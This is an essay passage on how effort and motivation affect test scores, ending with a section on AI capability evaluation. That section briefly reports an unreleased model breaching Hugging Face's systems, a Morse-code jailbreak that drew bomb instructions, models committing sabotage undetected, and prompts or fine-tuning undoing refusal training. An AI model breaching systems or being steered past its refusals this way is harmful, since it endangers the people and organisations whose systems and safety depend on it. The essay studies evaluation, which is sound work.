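For more than a decade, the most influential estimate for intelligence tests was much larger than the one for American mathematics. It came from *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011), which combined experiments that randomly assigned people to take an IQ test with or without a material reward. The experiments covered 46 samples and 2,008 people. On average, rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.89), or 9.6 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15.

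The paper also reported that rewards raised scores by 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQs, but by only 0.26 in the others. In its data, large rewards raised scores by 1.63 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for small ones. If these results had held up, a low IQ score from a research study without rewards would have been very weak evidence of low ability.

One of the experiments was a 1978 study by the child psychologist Stephen Breuning and Zella, in which record albums, portable radios and tickets to sporting events supposedly raised the IQ scores of high-school students in special education classes. In 1987, the American National Institute of Mental Health concluded that Breuning had fabricated results in research it had funded, but its investigation did not cover this study. Russell Warne, a psychologist who studies intelligence, later gathered evidence that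 the study was fraudulent too, and the journal retracted it. Warne (2025) explains in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* that it had supplied almost a quarter of the data in the meta-analysis and reported stronger effects than nearly all the other studies.

Duckworth and two of her co-authors then repeated the analysis without it. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) quotes their retraction notice of 1 May 2025. Removing the study reduced the average effect, to 0.47 by Warne's account, but left it statistically significant. In 2011, only one of four tests had indicated publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to get published more often than studies that don't. All four now gave strong evidence of it. After an adjustment, the estimate fell to 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, and its confidence interval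 included zero.

The adjustment, called trim-and-fill, assumes that without publication bias the results would scatter evenly around the true effect. Where studies with low results seem to be missing, it adds imaginary ones to restore the balance and recalculates the average. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that this can make the estimate too low by correcting for bias that doesn't exist. But in the blog's simulations, the method generally failed to remove bias that did exist, which leaves the estimate too high. The figure of 0.16 is therefore rough, and an interval that includes zero does not show that the effect is zero.

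The authors retracted the whole paper, including a separate study of later outcomes that the fraud had not affected. The paper's finding about low IQ scores now needs new evidence, since Breuning's invented data described students in special education. Duckworth told Warne that she and her co-authors were working on a larger, updated meta-analysis.

### Newer trials with adults

Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, and Gilles Gignac had already questioned the larger estimate in 2022. In three studies of 3,007 people, they found a correlation of about 0.28 between test scores and the effort people reported. They also ran three randomised trials with 1,201 people, some of whom could earn money for doing well. No single trial found a statistically significant effect, and larger payments worked no better than smaller ones. The combined estimate of the effect of incentives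 was 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points.

This almost matches the adjusted meta-analysis, and Warne considers it better evidence. The most recent experiment in the meta-analysis was from 1994, before psychologists began publishing their plans in advance to discourage selective reporting. He concludes that unmotivated people do not undermine IQ as a measure of intelligence. Warne has an interest in that conclusion, as chief scientist at a company that sells an online IQ test, but his account of the figures agrees with the retraction notice.

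Three non-significant trials can together be evidence of a small effect. In a simple comparison between two equal groups totalling 1,201 people, the margin of error would be about 0.11 standard deviations. An estimate of 0.17 would then suggest a true effect between roughly 0.05 and 0.28, which is small for one person's IQ score but probably not zero.

### Why people's reports of their own effort mislead

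The correlation of 0.28 may overstate how much trying harder raises scores, because researchers usually ask about effort after the test, when people have a fair idea of how it went. Suppose two women concentrate equally hard on a set of puzzles. One solves most of them and remembers being absorbed, while the other gets stuck and remembers her mind wandering. If each rates her effort by how the test felt, the more successful woman will report more effort, even though they tried equally hard. Duckworth and her colleagues gave a similar warning in 2011.

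Bates tested this idea with 393 adults, who rated how hard they intended to try, spent 90 seconds judging whether short sentences were true, and then rated how hard they had tried. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with each other. But the rating after the test had a correlation of 0.24 with scores, and the rating before it only 0.03. Bates took this as a sign that performance shapes people's reports of effort, not the other way round.

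Another explanation is that people may sincerely plan to concentrate and then lose interest, a change that only a later report can capture. The result can't influence a rating made before the test, but that rating misses what happens during the test. Other data also suggest that some of the link between effort and scores remains when people report their effort beforehand. Myers and Finney found in 2019 that effort predicted scores with a coefficient of 0.29 when reported after the test and 0.16 when reported before it.

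Students may also understate their effort. In the German experiment, students in every group, even those who expected a grade, said they would have tried harder under one of the other conditions. The OECD suggests they were playing down their effort so they could blame wrong answers on not trying rather than on lack of ability. If successful people overstate their effort and unsuccessful people understate it, the correlation between reported effort and scores becomes stronger.

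In PISA 2018, Germany had one of the highest shares of students who said they had held back effort. Those answers cannot show how much German scores would rise if PISA counted, and the 2001 experiment suggests the rise might be small.

### Using a bonus to isolate the effect of effort

Researchers can randomly assign a bonus but cannot randomly assign effort. Bates therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the suspected cause (here effort) without affecting the outcome in any other way. In its simplest form, the calculation is

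effect of effort on scores = effect of the bonus on scores ÷ effect of the bonus on effort.

If a bonus raises effort by 0.2 standard deviations and scores by 0.05, then one standard deviation more effort raises scores by 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25 standard deviations. The method can detect an important effect of effort even when the bonus raises scores only slightly. Because people receive the bonus at random, abler or more confident people should not be more common in one group.

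In his second study, Bates had 500 adults take a three-minute test of ten paper-folding puzzles. Half were then offered £2 if they beat their score on a similar test. Everyone rated how hard they intended to try, then took the second test. The bonus raised intended effort, but the estimated effect of effort on scores was only 0.04 standard deviations.

The third study repeated the experiment with 1,237 adults and a different effort questionnaire. The bonus again raised intended effort, and the estimated effect of effort on scores was 0.27 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.62). Since neither estimate differed significantly from zero, Bates concluded that effort has little or no causal effect on cognitive scores. He drew a comparison with eyesight, where trying harder does not let someone see an image too faint for their eyes to detect.

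The data do not support such a firm conclusion. An estimate of 0.27 is almost the same as the correlation of 0.28 that Bates considers mostly misleading, and it exceeds 0.2, the limit he had set in advance for a small effect. The second study's estimate was close to zero but very imprecise. Its significance test (p = 0.89) implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.6. Bates also combined the two studies' p-values into one of 0.40, but this means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they are also compatible with a substantial one.

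The intervals are so wide because the bonus did not change effort much. In the invented example above, suppose chance shifts the difference in scores by 0.05 either way. Dividing by 0.2 turns that into an error of 0.25, so the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, the test statistic for the instrument's effect on the suspected cause should be at least 10. For the bonus's effect on effort, it was 10.8 in the second study, which is barely enough, and 28.1 in the third.

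The calculation also depends on the questionnaire accurately measuring effort. Someone who has just heard about a £2 bonus may promise to try harder and then work as before. Her effort rating would rise without any change in her score, and in the model this would count as evidence that effort has no effect.

In the third study, intended effort correlated 0.36 with scores on the test that followed and 0.27 with scores on the test people had already taken. Doing well on the first test may have made people keener to try on the second. Asking about effort before a test therefore doesn't prevent performance from influencing the answers if people have just taken a very similar test.

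### Do the results conflict?

The estimates from the American mathematics research and the newer IQ research are fairly close, although one team describes a substantial improvement and the other a negligible one. The table puts all the estimates on the same scale, and the last column shows what each would mean on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, like an IQ test.

| Evidence | People | Effect of incentives (standard deviations) | On an IQ scale (points) |
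|---|---|---|---|
| Gneezy and colleagues, American students | 447 | 0.24 | 3.6 |
| Duckworth and colleagues, original meta-analysis | 2,008 | 0.64 | 9.6 |
| Same, without the fraudulent study | 1,523 | 0.47 | 7.1 |
| Same, also adjusted for publication bias | 1,523 | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| Bates and Gignac, three trials | 1,201 | 0.17 | 2.5 |

The margin of error for the American students runs from about 0.12 to 0.36, which includes 0.17. The teams differ mainly in what they compare the effect with. A psychologist who tests one person can reasonably ignore 2.5 IQ points, because for most tests that is within the margin of error of a single score. A similar effect matters more to a ministry that compares countries, because a national tendency to try less does not average out, and 24 PISA points were enough to move the United States up 17 places.

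The people and the tests also differed. Bates recruited his 500 and 1,237 adults through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research and records how often researchers approve their work. They had volunteered, had a record to protect, and took puzzle tests that lasted three minutes each. Many were probably trying already, so a bonus would have little effect. The American students had not volunteered for a mathematics test, and money helped them most in the second half, after unpaid students had begun to give up. Extra effort may raise scores a good deal when people are barely trying, but hardly at all when they are close to their best. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the same people both short and long tests, with and without rewards.

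Incentive experiments may also understate how much effort affects scores, because money is a weak way to increase effort. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues reviewed economics experiments on many kinds of task and found that, after correction for publication bias, payment had a weak effect even in the laboratory. If payment hardly changes how hard people work, a small change in their scores is little evidence of what a large change in effort would do.

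A small average gain can also come from a large effect on a few people. If everyone would score 0.17 standard deviations higher with a reward, nobody's score is far wrong. If one person in ten would score 1.7 standard deviations higher and the rest would not change, the average gain is the same, but one score in ten is badly misleading. Warne accepts that a bored person who answers at random will do terribly. When only a few students have stopped trying, a school would do better to find them, as Wise recommended, than to adjust everybody's score.

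In a Swedish project led by Johansson (2020, *Are the students' scores in PISA valid?*), researchers linked students' PISA 2018 results to their grades and their scores on national tests, which have higher stakes. PISA and national test scores agreed more closely among students who reported more motivation for PISA, as one would expect if some unmotivated students did worse on PISA than they could have. The researchers concluded that probably only a relatively small group would score significantly higher if PISA affected their grades.

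The comparison isolates effort less cleanly than an experiment can, because PISA and the national tests measure somewhat different things. PISA results in reading, mathematics and science correlated more strongly with one another than with Swedish results in the same subjects. Johansson thinks that PISA may depend more on general cognitive ability, or on familiarity with its format. A student could therefore do worse on PISA than on a national test even if she tried equally hard on both.

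Besides effort, schools' exclusion of a substantial number of low-performing students also distorted Sweden's average in PISA 2018. Johansson's team estimated that these exclusions significantly affected the national result. They also concluded that low motivation alone could not explain the large gaps between Europe and East Asia.

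## Whether effort on a test predicts performance elsewhere

Paying people to try usually raises their scores only slightly, but an employer or a college could still learn something useful from how hard they try without payment. The girl who clicked through her algebra test scored 11 out of 30, which understates her algebra. Her score is still a useful sign of how she works elsewhere if she treats homework and part-time jobs the same way, but not if she was just thinking about lunch during the test.

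Duckworth and colleagues described how effort on an IQ test can make the scores worse or better at predicting how people's lives turn out. The scores predict worse when effort has little to do with lasting, useful traits, because it then adds error. When effort comes from traits that also help at school and work, such as competitiveness or compliance with authority, the scores predict better than ability alone would.

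The invented example from the first section shows how strong the link has to be. The scores there had a variance of 100 when students tried as much as they liked and 80 when all of them tried equally hard. Suppose a firm rates job performance on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and that performance has a covariance of 4 with ability and c with motivation. With motivation left in, the correlation between scores and job performance is

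(4 + c) ÷ √100 = (4 + c) ÷ 10.

If everyone tries equally hard, the correlation between test scores and job performance is 4 ÷ √80, or about 0.45. Leaving motivation in improves the prediction only if c is above 0.47, which means a correlation of at least 0.15 between motivation and job performance. That threshold is low, but the motivation in question is willingness to try on this test, and the firm needs evidence that this willingness is related to job performance.

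### Cashiers on test and at work

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared what supermarket cashiers could do with what they ordinarily did. Their two samples, of 635 and 735 cashiers from 12 chains, included new recruits and established staff (Xu, 2010, *Predicting Top Performance*). They measured maximum performance with a short job test, on which the cashiers knew they were being evaluated and had accepted an instruction to do their best. They measured typical performance from the cashiers' daily work over four weeks.

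Speed on the test and speed at work had a correlation of 0.14 in one sample and 0.32 in the other. For accuracy, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.17. If speeds follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.32 means that a cashier who is faster than average on the test has about a 60% chance of being faster than average at work. With a correlation of 0.14, her chance is only about 55%. Xu notes that the measures were highly reliable, so random measurement error explains little of why the correlations are low.

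A supermarket that hired the fastest people on the test would therefore gain little speed on ordinary shifts. But the correlations alone do not show that motivation is the reason. Ordinary shifts may call for other skills, such as dealing with customers, and Sackett and his colleagues did not measure how hard the cashiers were trying.

### Ninety minutes of checking prices

Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, measured effort while people worked. Student volunteers imagined working for a computer retailer and looked up competitors' prices on two real websites. After ten minutes of practice, they worked alone for an hour and a half on computers that also had games and open internet access, while software recorded everything they did. About halfway through, the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes and left. If asked, the experimenter said only that this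 was a check on how they were doing. Eight of the 150 volunteers quit early because they found the task too boring or too tiring, and technical faults spoiled the data of four more, leaving 138.

| | Alone, first period | Observed | Alone, second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
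| Correlation of performance with time on task | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of performance with clicks | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of performance with knowledge | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of performance with efficient searching | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The results mostly fit Sackett's account. Under observation, people worked harder and found more prices, and their performance was less closely related to effort and more closely related to knowledge and skill. But effort still mattered. When Klehe and Anderson predicted observed performance from all their measures together, time on task had a standardised coefficient of 0.29, the same as knowledge, and efficient searching had 0.40. (A standardised coefficient is how many standard deviations the prediction rises when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.) They concluded that a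 pure measure of ability may be hard to obtain even under maximum conditions.

Observation made people try harder on average but did not make their effort more uniform. The standard deviation of time on task was 24 percentage points both in the first period and under observation, and the spread in clicks rose slightly. This contradicts the part of the account that says observation weakens the influence of motivation by making everyone try about equally hard. The observer was a silent experimenter, and a strict manager timing the work might have produced more uniform effort.

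The study also gives a rough idea of how stable effort is. Time on task in the first period correlated at 0.49 with time on task in the second, and clicks correlated at only 0.24, even though the same people were doing the same task in the same place less than an hour apart. Some of the instability is measurement error, and the experimenter's visit may have unsettled people, but a school should hesitate to treat a student's effort on one morning as a fixed trait.

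Observation also makes it harder to find out whether effort on a test predicts effort at work. Firms often judge performance by asking supervisors, and people work harder when a supervisor is watching. Sackett and his colleagues found that supervisors' ratings of cashiers were more closely related to maximum than to typical performance. A firm that checked its selection test against such ratings could conclude that motivation hardly matters, even though it matters a good deal when the supervisor is away.

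### Which kind of performance an employer wants

Klehe and Latham avoided this problem in their MBA study because classmates, rather than supervisors, rated the students. In predicting performance in ordinary teamwork, ability had a standardised coefficient of 0.29 and motivation 0.33. For the five-day project, ability had a coefficient of 0.65 and motivation did not add significantly to the prediction. As in the price-checking study, the spread of performance did not shrink significantly when the pressure rose.

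They concluded that, in hiring, a structured interview about what applicants have done or would do in difficult situations suits jobs that depend on everyday performance, while a test of relevant knowledge suits jobs such as firefighting, where people must perform in emergencies. Xu contrasts Canadian accountancy firms, which depend on their staff's best work in the months before the tax deadline, with an insurance company, which needs its sales staff to perform steadily all year.

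Studies of other jobs have found similar results. In *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007), Witt and Spitzmüller reported that general mental ability was related to maximum performance but not to typical performance in samples of 96 programmers and 181 cash vault workers. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that ability mattered more than motivation for performance in training and laboratory tasks, but that the two mattered about equally for job performance.

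Employers have good reason to care about motivation, but that doesn't make a test score a good measure of it. Klehe and Latham measured motivation through interviews about teamwork, which was also what they wanted to predict. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that measures of people's current motivation predicted performance better than measures of motivation as a lasting trait. This makes it hard to infer a lasting disposition from a test, because a person's current motivation during an algebra survey is specific to that survey. Xu's own study of 48 sushi chefs found that conscientiousness, the obvious candidate for such a disposition, did not significantly predict the gap between a chef's best and ordinary work. However, a sample that small could easily miss a modest link.

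### A dull test and later earnings

The best evidence that effort on a test can matter years later comes from a coding-speed test that requires almost no knowledge. More than 12,000 young Americans took it as part of a set of tests in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, with no reward for their scores. They used a key to match words to four-digit numbers. Most people who can read can do this, so a low score may largely reflect a lack of effort.

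Segal (2012), in *Working When No One Is Watching*, found that among men of similar cognitive ability, those with higher coding-speed scores went on to earn more. Duckworth and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the work, reported that coding speed correlated more weakly with the other tests than any of those tests did with one another, and that it predicted income best among the least educated.

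Segal offered two kinds of evidence against the explanation that coding speed is an ability in its own right and that employers pay for quick, accurate clerical work. First, potential recruits to the American military scored higher than the survey's participants, although they were less educated. The recruits presumably wanted to get in, so the comparison shows that a reason to try can raise the score. Second, in Segal's controlled experiments, intrinsic motivation (willingness to work without an outside reward) was an important component of scores on unpaid tests and was related to personality.

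This supports one claim of the ability-with-motivation interpretation, that trying when nothing is at stake can reflect something lasting and valuable. It gives less support to counting effort as part of an algebra score. A coding speed test is informative about motivation because it demands little else, whereas an algebra score depends heavily on knowing algebra. A school that wanted to measure students' willingness to try could add a few minutes of dull matching to the survey and report the result separately. This would also help the school interpret low algebra scores. A student who did badly on both tests might not have been trying on either, so the school would need to check her algebra score before acting on it.

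### Boys filmed during an IQ test

Duckworth and her colleagues followed boys from Pittsburgh into adulthood. This study was the half of their retracted paper that the fraud did not affect. The boys took a short IQ test at an average age of 12½ while being filmed for 15 minutes. Three raters, who knew neither the boys' scores nor the hypotheses, watched for signs of low motivation: refusing to attempt a task, needing the examiner to coax them, saying they wanted to stop, or answering "I don't know" almost immediately. The raters agreed closely.

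The researchers interviewed 251 of them at about age 24 and checked their criminal records up to age 26. They estimated how much of the variation in each outcome the IQ score predicted, and divided the score into intelligence and the traits behind test motivation. The last column below adds the variation predicted by each part. The two can be added because the model defined intelligence as the part of the score unrelated to those traits.

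| Outcome | IQ score | Intelligence | Traits behind motivation | Both parts, separately weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School performance in adolescence | 40.1% | 31.0% | 9.2% | 40.2% |
| Years of education | 15.2% | 11.1% | 4.9% | 16.0% |
| Employment | 5.0% | 1.6% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Criminal convictions | 3.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Taking motivation out of the IQ score reduced its predictive power by about a quarter for the two educational outcomes, 68% for employment and 84% for convictions. On these figures, the traits that made unemployed men uncooperative at 12 mattered more than their intelligence, but a researcher who saw only the IQ scores might conclude that the men lacked intelligence.

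An IQ score that includes effort predicts employment better than intelligence alone, so someone interested only in prediction has a reason to leave effort in. But intelligence and effort predict employment almost twice as well when each has its own weight. Effort has a small weight in the ordinary IQ score, which nobody chose and which is about right for predicting school performance but far too small for predicting employment. For selection, these results favour measuring effort and reporting it separately.

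The division between intelligence and motivation is less certain than it appears in the table. The model counts the whole overlap between motivation and IQ scores as motivation. But a boy who finds the puzzles too hard may say "I don't know" quickly and ask when he can leave, and raters may mark him as unmotivated. In that case, some of what the model counts as motivation is ability. The men who took part in the follow-up had also been more motivated as boys, done better at school and had fewer convictions than those who did not, so the results may not apply to the rest.

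Refusing a task in front of an adult who is encouraging you is also more drastic than clicking through a survey when nobody is watching. It resembles the behaviour that gets boys into trouble with teachers and employers, which may be why 15 minutes of it predicted outcomes 12 years later. The girl who clicked through the algebra test defied nobody, so her school should not assume that her clicking predicts later outcomes as well.

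Other research that Duckworth and her colleagues reviewed suggests that effort carries over between low-stakes tasks. Boe, May and Boruch analysed a 1995 international survey of mathematics and science, and used the share of optional background questions that students answered as a sign of persistence. This share accounted for 53% of the differences in mathematics scores between countries, but only 7% of the differences between students in the same classroom. Countries also differ in many other ways, including their schools, so the larger figure may be weak evidence about effort. The smaller figure suggests that a college would learn little about an individual applicant from this kind of persistence.

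### Tiring during a long examination

Persistence also matters on high-stakes tests. Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, used the college entrance exam records of 15 million Brazilian high-school students. Different students saw the same question at different points in the exam, so Reyes could separate the effect of a question's position from its difficulty. Students were 7.1 percentage points more likely to answer a question correctly at the beginning of the exam than at the end. Reyes used the decline in each student's performance to measure cognitive endurance, and found that students with more endurance later earned higher wages than others of similar ability.

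University admission depended on the result, so few of these students can have been indifferent to it. The decline probably reflects fatigue more than boredom, and Reyes defines endurance as the ability to keep performing on a demanding task. Researchers who study PISA often treat much the same decline as a sign of low effort. An advocate of the ability-only interpretation could still accept that endurance raises wages and count it as another ability.

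The longer a test is, the more endurance affects the scores. Suppose one student's chance of answering correctly falls steadily from 70% on the first question to 50% on the last, while another's stays at 60% throughout. They get the same total. On a test half as long, the first student would average 65% and score higher than the second. On a test twice as long, with the decline continuing at the same rate, she would average 50% and score lower. A university that shortens its entrance examination therefore changes which applicants it admits, even if it draws the questions from the same topics.

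This may be a reason to keep examinations long when they are used for selection, because degrees and jobs also require sustained concentration. But a teacher who wants to know which topics a student has yet to learn should trust the last pages of a long paper less, or spread the questions over several days.

### When the unpaid test starts to count

Effort on a low-stakes test is harder for an employer to use in selecting people than it was for the survey researchers to study, because the test is no longer low-stakes once applicants know it affects their chances. Duckworth and colleagues cite a comparison in which job applicants reported much more motivation for an employment test than people who already had the job (a difference of 0.92 standard deviations).

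Suppose a bank adds a coding-speed test to its application process because of Segal's results. Almost every applicant will match words to numbers as fast as possible, including those who would have given up after a minute in an unpaid survey, so the scores will mostly measure speed. Segal's correlation with earnings came from people who had no reason to try, and it may not hold among people who do. The bank could hide the purpose of the test, but applicants would object if they found out, and the test would stop working once word spread.

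Reyes's measure has an advantage here because it comes from an examination that already counted toward university admission. Students who tired quickly did so despite wanting a place. Coaching could still teach them to pace themselves, but the university could use the results without changing the stakes.

A ministry or researcher studying past survey data doesn't have to worry that students will change their behavior, because they have already taken the test. Effort on low-stakes tests is therefore more useful for studying groups than for choosing between applicants, whose performance employers and colleges most want to predict.

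### A useful predictor with the wrong name

Even a strong correlation between effort on an algebra test and later success would not make effort part of knowing algebra. Effort could be like the reading skill in Messick's example, which helps to predict some outcomes but still contaminates a score for subject knowledge. Similarly, a formula for predicting university grades would become more accurate if it included parents' income, but that would not mean that a student with rich parents knows more algebra than her answers show.

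A defender of the ability-with-motivation interpretation might reply that effort, unlike income, is something the student does. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* gives this reply some support by observing that many people don't use their full cognitive skills day to day because they lack an incentive. The same article also warns that low stakes may introduce construct-irrelevant variance into scores on cognitive tests. This warning is compatible with the observation because it concerns what a score labeled "cognitive ability" is supposed to mean, rather than how people behave.

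Suppose a college finds that scores from a low-stakes algebra test predict first-year grades better when they aren't adjusted for effort. It can reasonably use the unadjusted scores to estimate who will pass, under a label such as "predicted first-year grade". But if it sends the same scores to its mathematics department labeled "algebra", the department will place some students who know the material but didn't try hard on the test in a course that reteaches it.

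## The case for reporting the most an AI model can do

AI developers can also mislabel a score by reporting what a model did on one test as the most it can do. Suppose a developer tests how well a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, can find security flaws. The model gets 50 computer programs, each with one hidden flaw, and finds five of the flaws.

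Distraction is not a concern with the model, as it is with a human test-taker, but the instructions may have been unclear, or the model may have had no way to run the programs. It may have reached its computing limit before it finished. It may also have refused some of the tasks, because developers train models to turn down requests that look harmful. Without these obstacles, the same model might find 30 flaws.

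Under the AI version of the ability-only interpretation, a score of five out of 50 is a poor measure of what this model can do. People who take this view want developers to report a model's best performance, much as testers ask people to do their best on a test of maximum performance. Their term for bringing out that performance is "elicitation", which covers the prompts, tools, computing budget or training a tester uses.

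### Decisions that rely on a model's inability

A model that finds a flaw by more than luck is able to find it. If the model misses a flaw, the tester learns only that it failed under those conditions, just as Messick's misspelled words did not show that the child was unable to spell them. This difference hardly matters to someone choosing a model to draft letters, but it matters a great deal to a developer who plans to release a model on the grounds that it cannot help anyone build a weapon. Underestimating that model could lead to a disaster, while overestimating it would lead to unnecessary precautions.

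Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It recommends that developers make a strong case that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects developers to rely heavily at first on arguments of this kind, based on the limits of the models' capabilities. Later, the case may include assessments showing that the models cannot commit sabotage without anyone noticing.

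OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests meant to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in stages. The testing also depends on how much access outsiders will have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, its testers should train the model further, because attackers could do the same.

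On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in the framework. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and decided that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating therefore describes what Astra can do when well equipped, regardless of what it does for an ordinary user. OpenAI (2026) has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after another of its unreleased models had breached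 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic separates ability from refusal by testing two versions of the same model. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic describes a test of whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. A "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, fell well short of the capability needed. The fully trained version kept refusing. Testing only that version would not have shown whether the model was unable to run the campaign or unwilling to. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version when it ran this test on Claude Mythos 5.1.

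Safeguards outside the model can also hide an ability. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. A low biology score for Fable 5 might accurately describe what the public can get from it, but it would be poor evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

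*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives an example of what ordinary testing can miss. One system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release.

### What could replace trying

A tester can ask a student to do her best and use response times to check whether she did. It is less clear what trying would mean for a model. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They say a model "tries" to add two numbers if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding them, and they do not assume that models have intentions.

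Their full definition allows for the effects of prompts and other settings. A model has an ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds across many questions whenever it tries. A model that fails with one prompt may therefore still have the ability if it succeeds with another.

"Reliably" excludes luck. A program that produced words at random would eventually answer any question correctly, but nobody would call it knowledgeable. The requirement that the model be trying to do the task excludes successes that come from doing something else. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who separates Ming vases from forgeries by their condition, which works only as long as the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. They also cite a study of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts,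 such as checking whether the two statements shared words, and it did worse on questions designed to make those shortcuts fail. Looking for a model's real ability can therefore lower its score as well as raise it.

Harding and Sharadin propose deciding whether an output counts as an attempt by changing the question in two ways. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, a change that affects the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, should change its answer, but a rewording, such as "the sum of 23 and 34", should not. A model following an instruction to always output 57 fails the first check. A model following an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second, even if it happened to produce 57 the first time.

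A stock refusal also fails the first check, because it stays the same when the numbers change, so a tester can set it aside without guessing the model's motives. A wrong answer can still count as an attempt. If a model answers 56, and then 57 when the first number rises by one, it is attempting the addition and getting it wrong.

Suppose that in the security test the model refused to examine 25 of the 50 programs and made a real attempt at the other 25. It found five flaws, so its success rate was 10% overall but 20% on the programs it tried. Counting only those programs resembles discarding a student's rapid guesses, and it has the same weakness. If the model refused the programs that looked most dangerous, and those were also the hardest, 20% would be too high for the full set. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range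 of questions.

A tester using their test can also mistake inability for a lack of trying. A model that doesn't know Morse code might give the same reply to every Morse message. The tester would discard these replies as non-attempts because they don't vary with the message, and would lose the evidence that the model can't read Morse. Researchers who study people have the same difficulty when a student skips every question on quadratic equations.

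Another problem is that two different tasks can pass the same checks. Suppose a user tells a model to add two numbers and then add 1. The model answers 58 when asked for 23 + 34. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so they pass the checks as failed attempts at ordinary addition. Harding and Sharadin could reply that "adding and then adding one" explains the answers better, and their full definition requires the best explanation. But the tester then has to think of that explanation, which may be difficult for a task more complicated than a sum.

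Harding and Sharadin present the two checks as only one way to apply their definition, and they concede that the checks will not always work. In translation, for example, almost any change to a sentence changes the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. They think testers may sometimes have to study a model's internal workings to find out what it is doing.

The definition has trouble with a model that cannot try. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have long raised this objection to similar accounts of human ability. One fix is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. Harding and Sharadin measure this availability by how likely the model is to produce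 the action.

This is a reasonable fix, but the actions available depend on who is using the model. Harding and Sharadin report that further training easily undoes refusal training, and that suitable prompts can get around it. They infer that refusal training leaves most abilities intact and makes models less likely to use them. Someone who has the weights may easily get a model to do something that is almost impossible to get it to do through a chat window.

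### Fair comparisons between machines and people

Psychologists who study infants and animals had to separate ability from behaviour long before AI developers did. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should take the same care with machines. Infants may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects floated without support, the infants stared for longer, as if surprised.

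Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure to master it is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

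Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or adapting the task to each. For example, some image-recognition systems have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently label a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd to a person. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

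In another case, researchers tested people to find small pieces of photographs from which they could still recognise an object, such as an aeroplane. When the pieces got slightly smaller, people's accuracy collapsed, while machines' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers concluded that machines recognise objects in a fundamentally different way from people. But when another team chose the pieces by testing machines, the machines' accuracy collapsed too.

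One difference survived this kind of scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine did little or no better than chance. Neither poor visual acuity nor a restricted choice of labels could explain the failure. The result was good evidence about networks of that design, but not about the very different systems that followed.

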